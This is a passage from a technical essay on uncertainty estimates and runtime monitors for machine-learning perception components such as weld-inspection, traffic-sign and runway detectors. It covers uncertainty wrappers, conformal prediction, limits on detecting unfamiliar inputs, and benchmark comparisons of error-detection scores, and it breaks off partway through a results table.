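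A leaf with 1,000 cases and 10 errors has an observed error rate of 1% and a bound of about 2.4%. The leaf with no errors gets a worse bound because it has fewer cases. This caution is sensible, but it greatly raises the bounds for rare conditions. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) notes that inputs with a particular defect may be scarce in a representative sample and difficult to collect.

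The wrapper then adds the chance q that the component is outside its intended conditions. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst, that every answer there is wrong. The combined bound is:

total ≤ u(1 − q) + q

With a leaf bound of 2.4% and a 0.5% chance (q) of being outside the intended conditions, the total is 0.024 × 0.995 + 0.005, or about 2.9%. If GPS shows that the car is certainly outside, q and the total are both 1. In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give example outputs for one speed-limit sign at 99.99% confidence: below 0.2% in dry weather in Germany, below 1.7% in heavy rain there, and below 100% in New York, which gives no assurance.

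The same formula can be used in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues want the component to miss fewer than 0.2% of signs without a warning, at 99.99% confidence. On a test set of 100,000 stop signs, it would have to miss fewer than 149 without a warning. The table shows how the testing requirement changes as they take more into account, with each row adding to those above it.

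| Taken into account | Highest miss rate that testing may leave open |
|---|---|
| Testing alone, with use outside the intended conditions ruled out | 0.20% |
| A 0.05% chance of use outside those conditions | 0.15% |
| A runtime monitor that detects at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| A GPS check that detects about half of the use outside | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images | 0.15% |

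The monitor in this example detected 85 of about 200 misses, or 42%, but the calculation uses only 30% because the sample is small. The formula from Kläs and colleagues slightly overstates the monitor's benefit, since it doesn't scale the detected share by the probability of being within the intended conditions. With these figures the discrepancy is about 3 in 10 million. The estimated 0.05% probability of use outside those conditions matters far more. It depends partly on expert judgement, because Kläs and colleagues see no purely statistical way to obtain it in most cases. If the experts put it at 0.2%, even a perfect model would miss the target unless some check caught part of that use.

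The tree's sharp boundaries can give nearly identical inputs very different estimates. For example, a pedestrian 14.9 metres from the camera may fall into one leaf and a pedestrian at 15.1 metres into another with a much higher bound. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tried five ways of smoothing the jump and judged random forests, which average many trees, the most promising. All five made the estimates harder to interpret and slower to compute. Some blend the values of several leaves, so in the worst case an auditor tracing one estimate through a tree eight levels deep would have to follow 256 leaves instead of one.

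### Tests on traffic signs and blood samples

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested the wrapper on traffic signs as a car approaches them. They started from 1,307 series of real photographs and added nine artificial defects, including rain, haze, motion blur and dirt on the lens, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. The model misread 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced this to 5.6% on average and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

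The Brier score is the average squared difference between the wrapper's stated chance of error and what happened (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer), so lower is better. On single images, the basic wrapper scored 0.0661, only 9% better than the 0.0726 it would have scored by always stating the overall error rate. Knowing about rain and darkness therefore helped little in identifying wrong answers.

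An extended wrapper did much better by also using the series itself, for example the share of earlier images on which the model gave the current answer. It scored 0.0356 on the voted answers, compared with 0.0526 for the overall error rate, an improvement of 32%. It could assign its lowest bound, 0.72%, to 65.9% of cases at 99.9% confidence. Most of the gain came from the consistency of the model's successive answers rather than from the weather. An operator can still understand this signal, but it is only available when the component observes the same object several times.

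Groß and colleagues also tested multiplying the chances of error for successive images as if the errors were independent, so that two images at 5% each would give 0.25%. The resulting estimates were badly overconfident because a problem such as a dirty lens spoils every image in the series.

The medical test used blood samples from 100 healthy donors, with tens of thousands of cells measured per sample. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) wrapped small neural networks that identify four types of immune cell. The factors included how crowded a cell's region of the plot was and whether neighbouring cells had received the same label. For lymphocytes, the best wrapper scored 0.00255, while the overall error rate would have scored 0.00468. For natural killer cells, the scores were 0.00429 and 0.00656. These gains are larger than those of the basic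 wrapper on traffic signs, and the cell-identifying networks were already very accurate.

They then added up the bounds for individual cells to give a range for each cell type's share of the sample. Samples with visible mistakes tended to get wider ranges, so a technician could use the ranges to decide which samples to check. In some cases, such as sample 18, the range was too narrow to include the true share. The calculation assumes that cells are independent, but Jöckel and colleagues suggest that cells from the same donor are not. The calibration data contained 2.3 million cells but only 33 donors. If donors are the proper unit, then even if none of the 33 had a problem, the data would support only the claim that fewer than 13% of donors are problematic, at the study's 99% confidence level.

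Both tests left out the part of the wrapper that estimates q, the chance of being outside the intended conditions, because all the data came from within those conditions. The tests therefore support the leaf bounds, subject to the reservation about independence, but give no evidence on q.

### What a non-developer can do with each

Suppose oil mist slowly coats the lens of a weld camera. The displayed Mahalanobis distance might rise from 2 to 6. This number has no natural unit, and the operator can't tell from it whether the lens, the lamp or the weld has changed. At most, it can support a standing instruction to inspect any part that scores above a certain value. SafeML might report a distance of 0.4 for the last 120 photographs, which is a reason to examine the equipment and perhaps recheck the whole batch. A Wasserstein distance of 20 lumens on brightness readings would suggest the cause,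 but the same statistic on network features would not.

A rule check on brightness identifies the condition, which suggests the repair, but it doesn't show whether the model is making more mistakes. The wrapper gives both the condition and an upper limit on the error rate, such as "dirty lens, at most 3.4% wrong". The operator can weigh this limit against the consequences of an error. Under the weld competition's penalties, passing a weld makes sense only if the chance of a defect is below about 0.7%, so a weld with a 3.4% limit should go to a person. A leaf for welds judged sound would need roughly 1,000 calibration cases with no missed defects to justify passing them automatically at 99.9% confidence.

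A system can also use a bounded chance of error to respond automatically. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, consider a vehicle that estimates the tyre grip of the vehicle ahead. If the estimate is too low, the vehicle ahead may brake harder than expected. The system can discard an estimate whose uncertainty exceeds a limit and assume the worst case instead. It can also choose a more cautious value, just high enough to bring the uncertainty within the limit. Either way, the limit can depend on the situation and be looser at low speed, where a collision would do less harm.

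The wrapper's main advantage for auditors is that they can repeat each step. Someone outside the development team who has the rain reading, the tree and the calibration counts can recompute the bound and compare it with the errors later found in that leaf. A logged distance allows a similar comparison only if the developer also provides the feature extractor and the reference data. Shared definitions would help with both. Fraunhofer IESE's publicly funded project *UncertAInty* is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international specification for describing and measuring uncertainty in AI systems that is still in development.

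## What can and cannot be proved about these signals

The uncertainty wrapper's bounds depend on counting errors in data that represent the conditions of use. Conformal prediction depends on a similar count, but it works with any model and any score, and it returns a set of possible answers instead of an error rate. The set contains the true answer at an average rate, called coverage, that the developer chooses in advance (for example, 90%).

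### Conformal prediction by hand

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version, split conformal prediction, for models that predict a number. Adapted to a classifier, it has four steps:

1. Train the model on part of the labelled data and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on the other n labelled examples, the calibration set. Score each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
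3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score would be at most q.

Suppose nine calibration welds have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95. For 80% coverage, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so q is 0.70 and the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A photograph with probabilities of 84% for sound, 11% for cracked and 4% for porous gets the set {sound}. Another with probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15% gets {sound, cracked}, and the operator might send it to an inspector.

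For 90% coverage, k is 9 and q is 0.95, so the first photograph's set grows to {sound, cracked}. For 95%, k rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the set has to include every possible answer. A calibration set needs at least 19 examples to give informative sets at 95% coverage, and at least 999 at 99.9%.

Coverage can be proved if the nine calibration welds and the new weld are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the ten could have arrived is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new weld's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. The set misses the true answer only if the new score is above the eighth smallest of the other nine, which puts it in ninth or tenth place. The chance of that is 2 in 10, so coverage is 80%.

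The coverage guarantee holds even for a poor model, which needs larger prediction sets to reach the same coverage. It requires the calibration and runtime data to be exchangeable, and they no longer are if oil builds up on the lens after calibration.

The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With nine calibration welds, there is a 7% chance that the threshold covers fewer than 60% of future welds, which happens when at least eight of the nine scores fall among the lowest 60% of future scores. With 999 calibration welds, coverage would almost always be between 76% and 84%.

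### Average coverage and individual cases

Overall coverage can be 90% even when coverage is 95% for nine-tenths of cases and 45% for the other tenth, since 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If that tenth is the night shift, its operators would find the true answer missing 55% of the time, while the factory's records would still show the promised 90%. The same can happen to a rare class, such as defective welds.

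An operator would prefer a 90% coverage guarantee for every individual input. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can usefully offer such a guarantee without assumptions about the data. As Barber and colleagues restate the theorem, any method that offers it for all possible data distributions must return intervals of infinite average length at almost every input, except those with a positive chance of recurring exactly.

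A finite dataset will almost never contain the exact photograph in question. Similar photographs may be labelled "sound", but they carry no information about this one unless we assume that similar inputs have similar answers. Without that assumption, the method has to allow for every possible answer.

*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that others have proved similar limits for estimating a conditional mean. These limits matter for confidence scores because an output's chance of being wrong is a conditional mean: the average over identical inputs when a wrong output counts as 1 and a right one as 0.

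Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude way to achieve it is to set overall coverage at 99.5%. Only 0.5% of cases are then misses, so even if they all fell in one subgroup containing 10% of cases, its miss rate would be 5%. The higher coverage requires much wider intervals, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it must meet the guarantee for every possible subgroup of that size.

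Useful guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance. A developer can calibrate the day and night shifts separately to get 90% coverage on each, but each shift needs its own calibration data. If groups overlap, as "night shift" and "camera 3" do, Barber and colleagues use the widest interval required by any group the input belongs to.

This works well when the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data, but fails when the collection is too complex. For example, a developer might want coverage within every sufficiently large group of inputs that lie within some distance of a common centre. If distance depends on 2,048 features and there are only 1,000 labelled examples, one of their theorems rules out any real improvement on the crude method for exchangeable data.

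Later work mostly adds assumptions. For instance, *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* cites a method by Zhang and Candès that comes close to individual coverage if the scores follow a mixture distribution.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

When conditions change, an operator cannot in general estimate a component's new error rate from its inputs and scores without the true answers. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the source data and the new inputs, an operator could calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only by assuming enough about the change to determine how the true answers depend on the new inputs.

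Suppose a component checks welds for a dark line along the seam. Of 1,000 source welds, 200 have a line, and 160 of those are defective. The other 800 have no line, and 40 of those are defective. The component calls welds with a line defective at 80% confidence and the rest sound at 95% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. In the next 1,000 welds, 500 have a line. At least three explanations fit:

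| What changed | Defects missed | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines are more common but indicate defects as reliably as before | 25 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Defects are more common, but sound and defective welds look as they did before | 120 | 20 | 14.0% |
| New welding wire leaves harmless lines on 300 sound welds | 40 | 340 | 38.0% |

The inputs, answers and confidence scores are identical in all three cases. Averaging the scores gives an estimated error rate of 12.5%, which is correct only in the first case. Researchers call the first explanation covariate shift and the second label shift. An operator who assumes either one can calculate the error rate, but cannot tell from the unlabelled data here which assumption is true.

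Inspecting 50 of the welds with lines would help distinguish the explanations. On average, the inspector would find 40 defects under the first explanation, 48 under the second and 16 under the third.

Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and state that covariate shift and label shift imply different error rates for every classifier. Their derivation contains a sign error, and the two rates can be equal, for example when the source classes are equally common and the classifier splits them at the midpoint. The general theorem doesn't depend on this example.

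One practical estimator sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error rate. It then uses the share of new inputs below the same threshold as the estimated error rate. The estimator provably works for a simple artificial problem in which only the reliability of a misleading feature changes. On real images, the average error of its estimates ranged from under 1 percentage point for some new collections of familiar objects to 18 points for unfamiliar subtypes. An operator cannot tell from the unlabelled data which case applies.

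### When a detector can learn to spot unfamiliar inputs

A more modest aim is to detect unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs without estimating the harm they do. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of a 2022 paper, studies when a detector can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. It defines OOD detection as learnable if some algorithm approaches the best available detector as it receives more familiar examples, for every kind of unfamiliar input within a stated range.

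Detecting unfamiliar inputs is generally not learnable if they can overlap with familiar ones. A detector can avoid all mistakes on familiar inputs by flagging nothing, or on unfamiliar inputs by flagging everything, but it can't do both when some inputs could be either. Suppose a type of murky photograph makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. Flagging that type reduces total mistakes only if more than a quarter of all inputs are unfamiliar. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they can't be used to estimate the 30% or how common unfamiliar inputs will be.

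Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, detection is unlearnable for standard fully connected networks unless the number of possible inputs is finite. They prove similar impossibility results when success is measured by AUROC. Detection is learnable in some narrower settings. For example, it is learnable when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and, for each one, a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

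*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives more encouraging results. It lets the algorithm stop when it has seen enough examples, instead of fixing the sample size in advance. Detection then becomes learnable if a gap of known size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, though a lack of overlap between them is still not enough. The paper also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

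The detector measures an input's nearest-neighbour distance, which is its distance to the closest training example. It accepts the input if this distance is smaller than the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and flags it otherwise. No unfamiliar input can be that close to a training example, so the detector never accepts one, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without such a gap if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap and either one is smooth enough, with known limits on how quickly its density can change.

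The gap is hard to know because photographs of sound welds don't show how faint a crack can be. In the earlier pixel example, a hairline crack moved a photograph a distance of 707 and a slight brightening moved it 1,000. The threshold must be below 707 to catch the crack, but then a brighter photograph of a sound weld causes a false alarm unless the training set includes a similar one taken in similar light. A fainter crack would require a still lower threshold.

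Distance in a network's feature space can also fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from the classes it was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs. When they used Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

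### Why training doesn't teach a model to report its ignorance

Some developers train a single network to return a spread of plausible probabilities for each answer, which takes less compute than running an ensemble. A wide spread is supposed to indicate that the network has seen too little relevant data. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the usual training objectives don't reward spreads that match the network's actual uncertainty.

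Suppose a model is trained on ten tosses of a coin, five of them heads. It could report a 50% chance of heads with certainty, or report that the chance is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. A common training objective averages the squared error over the reported probabilities. If the next toss is heads, the certain report has an error of 0.5² = 0.25, while the spread-out report has an average error of (0.7² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.29. Tails gives the same figures. The extra error always equals the variance of the reported probabilities, so the certain report scores better regardless of how many tosses the model was trained on.

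Developers can counter this by adding a penalty for reports that are too narrow. In simulations with a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues found that the reported uncertainty then depended heavily on the penalty's strength. The table uses their entropy figures to estimate how many of 1,000 possible probabilities each report was spread over.

| Penalty strength | After 10 tosses | After 100,000 tosses |
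|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 167 | 3 |
| 1 | 784 | 9 |
| 10 | 995 | 29 |

With the three stronger penalties, uncertainty falls as data accumulate, so the reports carry some information. But after the same ten tosses, a developer can make the reports show anything from complete certainty to almost complete ignorance by changing one setting. An operator can't interpret the spread without knowing that setting.

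Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the result to a much wider range of training objectives. Their conditions don't cover every possible objective, so they conclude only that there "seems to be" none that rewards faithful reporting of uncertainty. They attribute the problem to the data, which contain outcomes such as heads or tails but never the underlying probabilities needed to check the reported uncertainty. In their view, any such report has to depend partly on prior assumptions.

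Later work avoids part of the problem by collecting more than one label for each input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) uses several labels to adjust an ordinary model's outputs after training, and *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) needs only two.

Two labels help because they show how much the true probabilities vary among photographs that a component rates the same. Suppose it rates a group of photographs at a 50% chance of a defect. If every photograph is equally likely to be labelled "defective" or not, two independent labels will both be "defective" a quarter of the time. If half the photographs clearly show a defect and half clearly don't, both labels will be "defective" half the time. Subtracting 0.5² from these rates gives the variance of the true probabilities, which is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.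 The method works for photographs that two inspectors can judge independently, but not for loans, because each loan has only one outcome.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a test that needs only one label per input. Among inputs with the same reported spread of probabilities, the observed frequency should match the average of that spread. The test could reveal that reports of "70%, give or take 5" are right 80% of the time while reports of "70%, give or take 20" are right 60% of the time, a difference that an ordinary calibration check would average out. The paper finds that some models tend to pass, but passing doesn't show that the 5 or the 20 is correct.

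### What an operator can say

Suppose a supplier calibrates a weld-inspection component separately on 999 day-shift and 999 night-shift photographs, with 90% coverage for each. The operator can say that the component's prediction sets will contain the true answer for about 90% of the welds on each shift, as long as new welds and photographs remain exchangeable with those used for calibration. The operator should also state the calibration date and how each group was defined, because the rate applies only to those groups under those conditions.

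The operator can't use this guarantee to certify a single weld. Before the next night-shift photograph arrives, 90% is a fair estimate of the chance that its set will contain the true answer. If the photograph is dark and smeared with oil, the chance may be 45%. The guarantee still holds as long as the average across all night-shift photographs is 90%.

An auditor can test the claim by inspecting a random sample of welds from one shift. If the claim is true, about 20 of 200 sets should be missing the true answer. If 30 are, the auditor has good reason to doubt the claim, since a result at least that bad would occur less than 2% of the time if it were true.

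## Benchmark tests of whether the signals pick out wrong outputs

Researchers cannot show by mathematics alone that a signal tracks errors, so they test signals on labelled data. But many of these tests measure how well a score separates unusual inputs from familiar ones, rather than wrong outputs from right ones.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, introduced the term out-of-model-scope (OMS) for inputs that a model gets wrong. They argue that a runtime monitor is meant to find these inputs, and that detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is only a proxy for this. Even a perfect OOD detector would reject unusual inputs that the model handles correctly and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong.

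The example of brightened photographs shows both mismatches. A network that sorts small pictures into 10 categories was right on 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and on 55.2% of the same pictures after strong brightening. In a test with 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 brightened ones, a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would reject exactly the brightened ones. At those accuracy rates, it would reject 552 correct outputs and accept 63 wrong ones.

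| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Brightened, rejected | 448 | 552 |
| Ordinary, accepted | 63 | 937 |

The detector catches 448 of the 511 errors, or 88%, but more than half of the answers it rejects are correct. With milder brightening, the network was right on 80.4% of pictures, and it is unclear whether such pictures should count as OOD. The OMS definition avoids that question because it depends only on whether the answer was right.

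Guérin and colleagues then ran the same comparison on a larger scale. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unusual images, for 27 pairings, and used two networks for each. Three of the nine sets showed new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained pictures altered to fool the network. They knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. In the median test on new kinds of object, where every answer about an unusual image is wrong by definition, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more in the tests with altered pictures, where it also rejected many correct answers.

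The 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. If a network is right on 93% of familiar images, a test with 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 new objects contains 10,700 errors. A perfect OOD detector misses the 700 errors on familiar images, or 6.5% of the total. With only 100 new objects, it misses 700 of 800 errors, or 87.5%. Even perfect OOD detection could therefore miss most errors where unusual inputs are rare.

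Which monitor does best also depends on the goal. Among the six real monitors in the study, one called Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the feature values seen in training and rejects anything that falls outside. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unusual images, so a buyer who went by OOD results might have passed it over. When its boxes covered only the training images that the network classified correctly, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

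### How the softmax score compares with its rivals

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared confidence scores from research fields whose methods had rarely been tested against each other. They used six image collections, including wildlife-camera photographs and tissue slides. The tests covered ordinary images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes.

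Their measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all acceptance thresholds. Suppose a component gives four answers which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Accepting the first one, two, three or four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 14.6%. If the wrong answer had ranked last, the average would be 6.3%. A lower AURC is better, and a component can achieve it either by making fewer errors or by ranking its wrong answers below its right ones.

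The table gives some of the results for convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition. ConfidNet is an extra network trained to predict the probability the classifier gave to the true answer. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an option to abstain and scores each output by how strongly the classifier favors abstaining.

| Score | Wildlife photographs | Tissue slides | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
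|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.2% | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Softmax averaged over dropout runs | 5.3% | 0.7% | 15.1% |
| ConfidNet | 14.3% | 0.5% | 13.2% |
| Deep Gamblers | 10.1% | 0.4% | 21.8% |

The specialised scores did better than softmax on the ordinary tissue slides but much worse on the wildlife photographs. Jaeger and colleagues found that no method proposed in the literature beat the softmax baselines (the first two rows) across the whole range of conditions. Mahalanobis distance and other OOD methods did best mainly when the new images were wholly unlike the known classes. For a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax on ordinary wildlife photographs, with an AURC of 18.8% against 8.6%. It did slightly better than softmax, at 4.9% against 5.3%, when the same kind of network was trained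 on house numbers and then tested on house numbers mixed with pictures of animals and vehicles.

They also tested whether separating data noise from disagreement between predictions helps in practice. In theory, disagreement should be the better signal for new classes, and noise the better signal for familiar ones. The noise measure did somewhat better on familiar images, but disagreement had no similar advantage on new classes. Operators should therefore be wary of a display that attributes a doubtful output to one cause or the other.

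Computers store numbers with limited precision, so very high softmax probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on one collection of everyday pictures, the AUROC for finding errors was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers. A log that stores confidence as "100%" could lose the same information, even if the component computed the confidence correctly.

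In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine scores on six medical datasets, including microscope images of kidney cells, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They trained most models five times from different random starting points, and used dropout in every model so that differences in training would not make a new method look better than the baseline. No score consistently beat the softmax baseline, and most of the scores also failed to do so on two further network designs.

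Ensembles show why the controls matter. They raised accuracy on the kidney cells from 66.3% to 68.2%, but across the datasets they were not consistently better at separating the remaining errors from correct answers. A hospital might still want an ensemble for its accuracy, but would have little reason to adopt one for detecting errors.

The scores had an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, so they do help distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. But when Bernhardt and colleagues set the threshold to flag 20% of correct outputs, the share of errors missed was still very high on most datasets, so a clinic that reviewed only flagged outputs would let many errors through.

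The two studies disagree about how to measure success. Jaeger and colleagues object to AUROC because a method that damages the classifier may add errors that are easy to spot and so raise its own score. Bernhardt and colleagues object to risk–coverage curves because a more accurate classifier looks better even if its confidence score is no more informative. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) suits a choice between complete components, while AUROC suits a choice between signals for a component already in place. The studies reached the same conclusion using different measures, which makes it more credible.

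### Whether newer scores overturn the result

Later work has mostly confirmed this finding. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform simple scores at finding errors. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under changed conditions in which no single score was always best.

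*ShiftGuard* (2026) tested combining a confidence signal with a distance signal on a 10-class image classifier. Feature distance carried some information about errors but ranked them less well than softmax confidence did. Adding distance to confidence and entropy made the ranking worse. Entropy added nothing to confidence because it ranked the outputs in almost exactly the same order as the maximum softmax probability.

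Distance may have done poorly because the classifier's most common mistakes were between cats and dogs. It labeled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. The source data contain plenty of both animals, so a photograph of a cat that resembles a dog is still close to those data. But it also lies near the boundary between the two classes, and softmax probabilities are sensitive to that.

There is still a case for looking beyond softmax. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that a network reduces a long list of features to one raw output per class before it computes the probabilities. Two images with very different features can therefore get the same confidence, and some confident errors may be detectable only in the features. This argument shows that softmax confidence leaves out information, but not that the missing information predicts errors. *ShiftGuard*'s simple distance did not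 recover anything useful from it.

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) changes the distance score so that it compares how close the input is to examples the model classified correctly with how close it is to examples the model got wrong. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the features, no other score catches more errors at the same rate of false alarms. This score fits the operator's question better, but it requires known errors. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used had misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, so most of the examples of errors would have to come from other labelled data.

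### The dispute over detecting unusual inputs

An operator may also want to know when an input is new, even if the model's answer is right. Li and colleagues, whose cat-and-aeroplane classifier failed to flag dogs as new, argue that the usual scores are unsuited even to this task. A large feature distance means that the network represents the input in an unusual way, and high uncertainty means that its output does not clearly favour one of the known classes, but neither is the same as the input coming from a different source.

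Researchers tested feature distance on four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each network, they also trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that uses the network's features to separate familiar from unusual images. The oracle was trained on examples of both kinds, which a real detector never has, but it still made mistakes on the harder sets. Because it draws only a straight boundary, it approximates the best possible detector and does not set a strict limit on performance.

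Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the features that best separated the two groups raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of unusual image made detection worse for others, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

Uncertainty scores fail differently, because they often confuse ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have more than one defensible label. Networks are uncertain about these photographs even though they are familiar, and uncertainty scores separated them from new kinds of object with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also give confident answers for many new objects. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images accepted over 60% of unusual ones on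 average.

Li and colleagues anticipate several replies:

- **Combine the two signals.** This helped on some sets of images and models but gave no consistent advantage, because both signals depend on the same features.
- **Train on examples of unusual inputs.** This improved detection of most kinds of new object. It also lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10%.
- **Use disagreement between models.** Disagreement shrinks as familiar training data accumulate, but new kinds of object remain just as new.
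- **Use a larger model.** Detection improved slowly with size. The oracle's shortfall was still more than 5 percentage points for the largest model, on a difficult set of new objects.
- **Model the source data directly.** A model can learn how probable an input is among familiar data, but an improbable input is not necessarily more probable under some other source.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) argues that some failures come from the benchmark. In one widely used test of subtle novelty, the supposedly novel examples included a class the model had already learned. Correcting the test raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911. A low benchmark result may therefore reflect a flawed test rather than a limit on detection. The paper presents this finding as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, and it doesn't show that the detection scores are reliable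 in general.

The distinction between OOD and OMS gives another answer. If a classifier assigns similar probabilities to "desk" and "lamp" for a familiar kind of photograph, a high uncertainty score wrongly flags the input as new but may rightly warn that the answer is wrong. Evidence that softmax scores are poor at detecting new inputs therefore doesn't show that they are poor at detecting errors, though it does count against a supplier who sells the same score for both purposes.

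The ranking of methods for detecting unusual medical images can reverse from one test to another. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) found that feature-based methods beat output-based ones on all three of its benchmarks, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.52 on one of them. *MARVEL* (2026) found the opposite on three other medical datasets, where softmax (output-based) scored between 0.85 and 0.92 and Mahalanobis distance (feature-based) between 0.68 and 0.73. The *MARVEL* networks were specially trained for the task, which may have favoured output scores. *CORE* (2026) also found that feature-based methods vary more in performance between network designs than other methods do. An operator can't assume that a ranking from one model will hold for another.

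The difficulty of the unusual images matters as much. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) built tests of increasing difficulty for 525 image classifiers. For each classifier, they ranked thousands of new categories by the average confidence it gave them, then tested it on separate images from those categories. Detection fell to near chance at the hardest level. This is partly guaranteed by the selection, because the hardest categories are the ones the confidence score already handled worst. But the study shows how a supplier could get a flattering result by testing on easy categories. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which look very similar.

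### Three monitors on a runway detector

The studies above mostly test one signal at a time. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three monitors around a model that locates the runway in pictures taken during landing. They trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others.

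The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against permitted ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach and a roll of up to 10 degrees either way. The OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges, and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training data. Both run before the model does. The OMS monitor runs afterwards and compares the model's internal values with boxes drawn around those that accompanied correct detections in training.

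The researchers express the results as shares of all images. Safety gain is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the model got right and the monitor rejected. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
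|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
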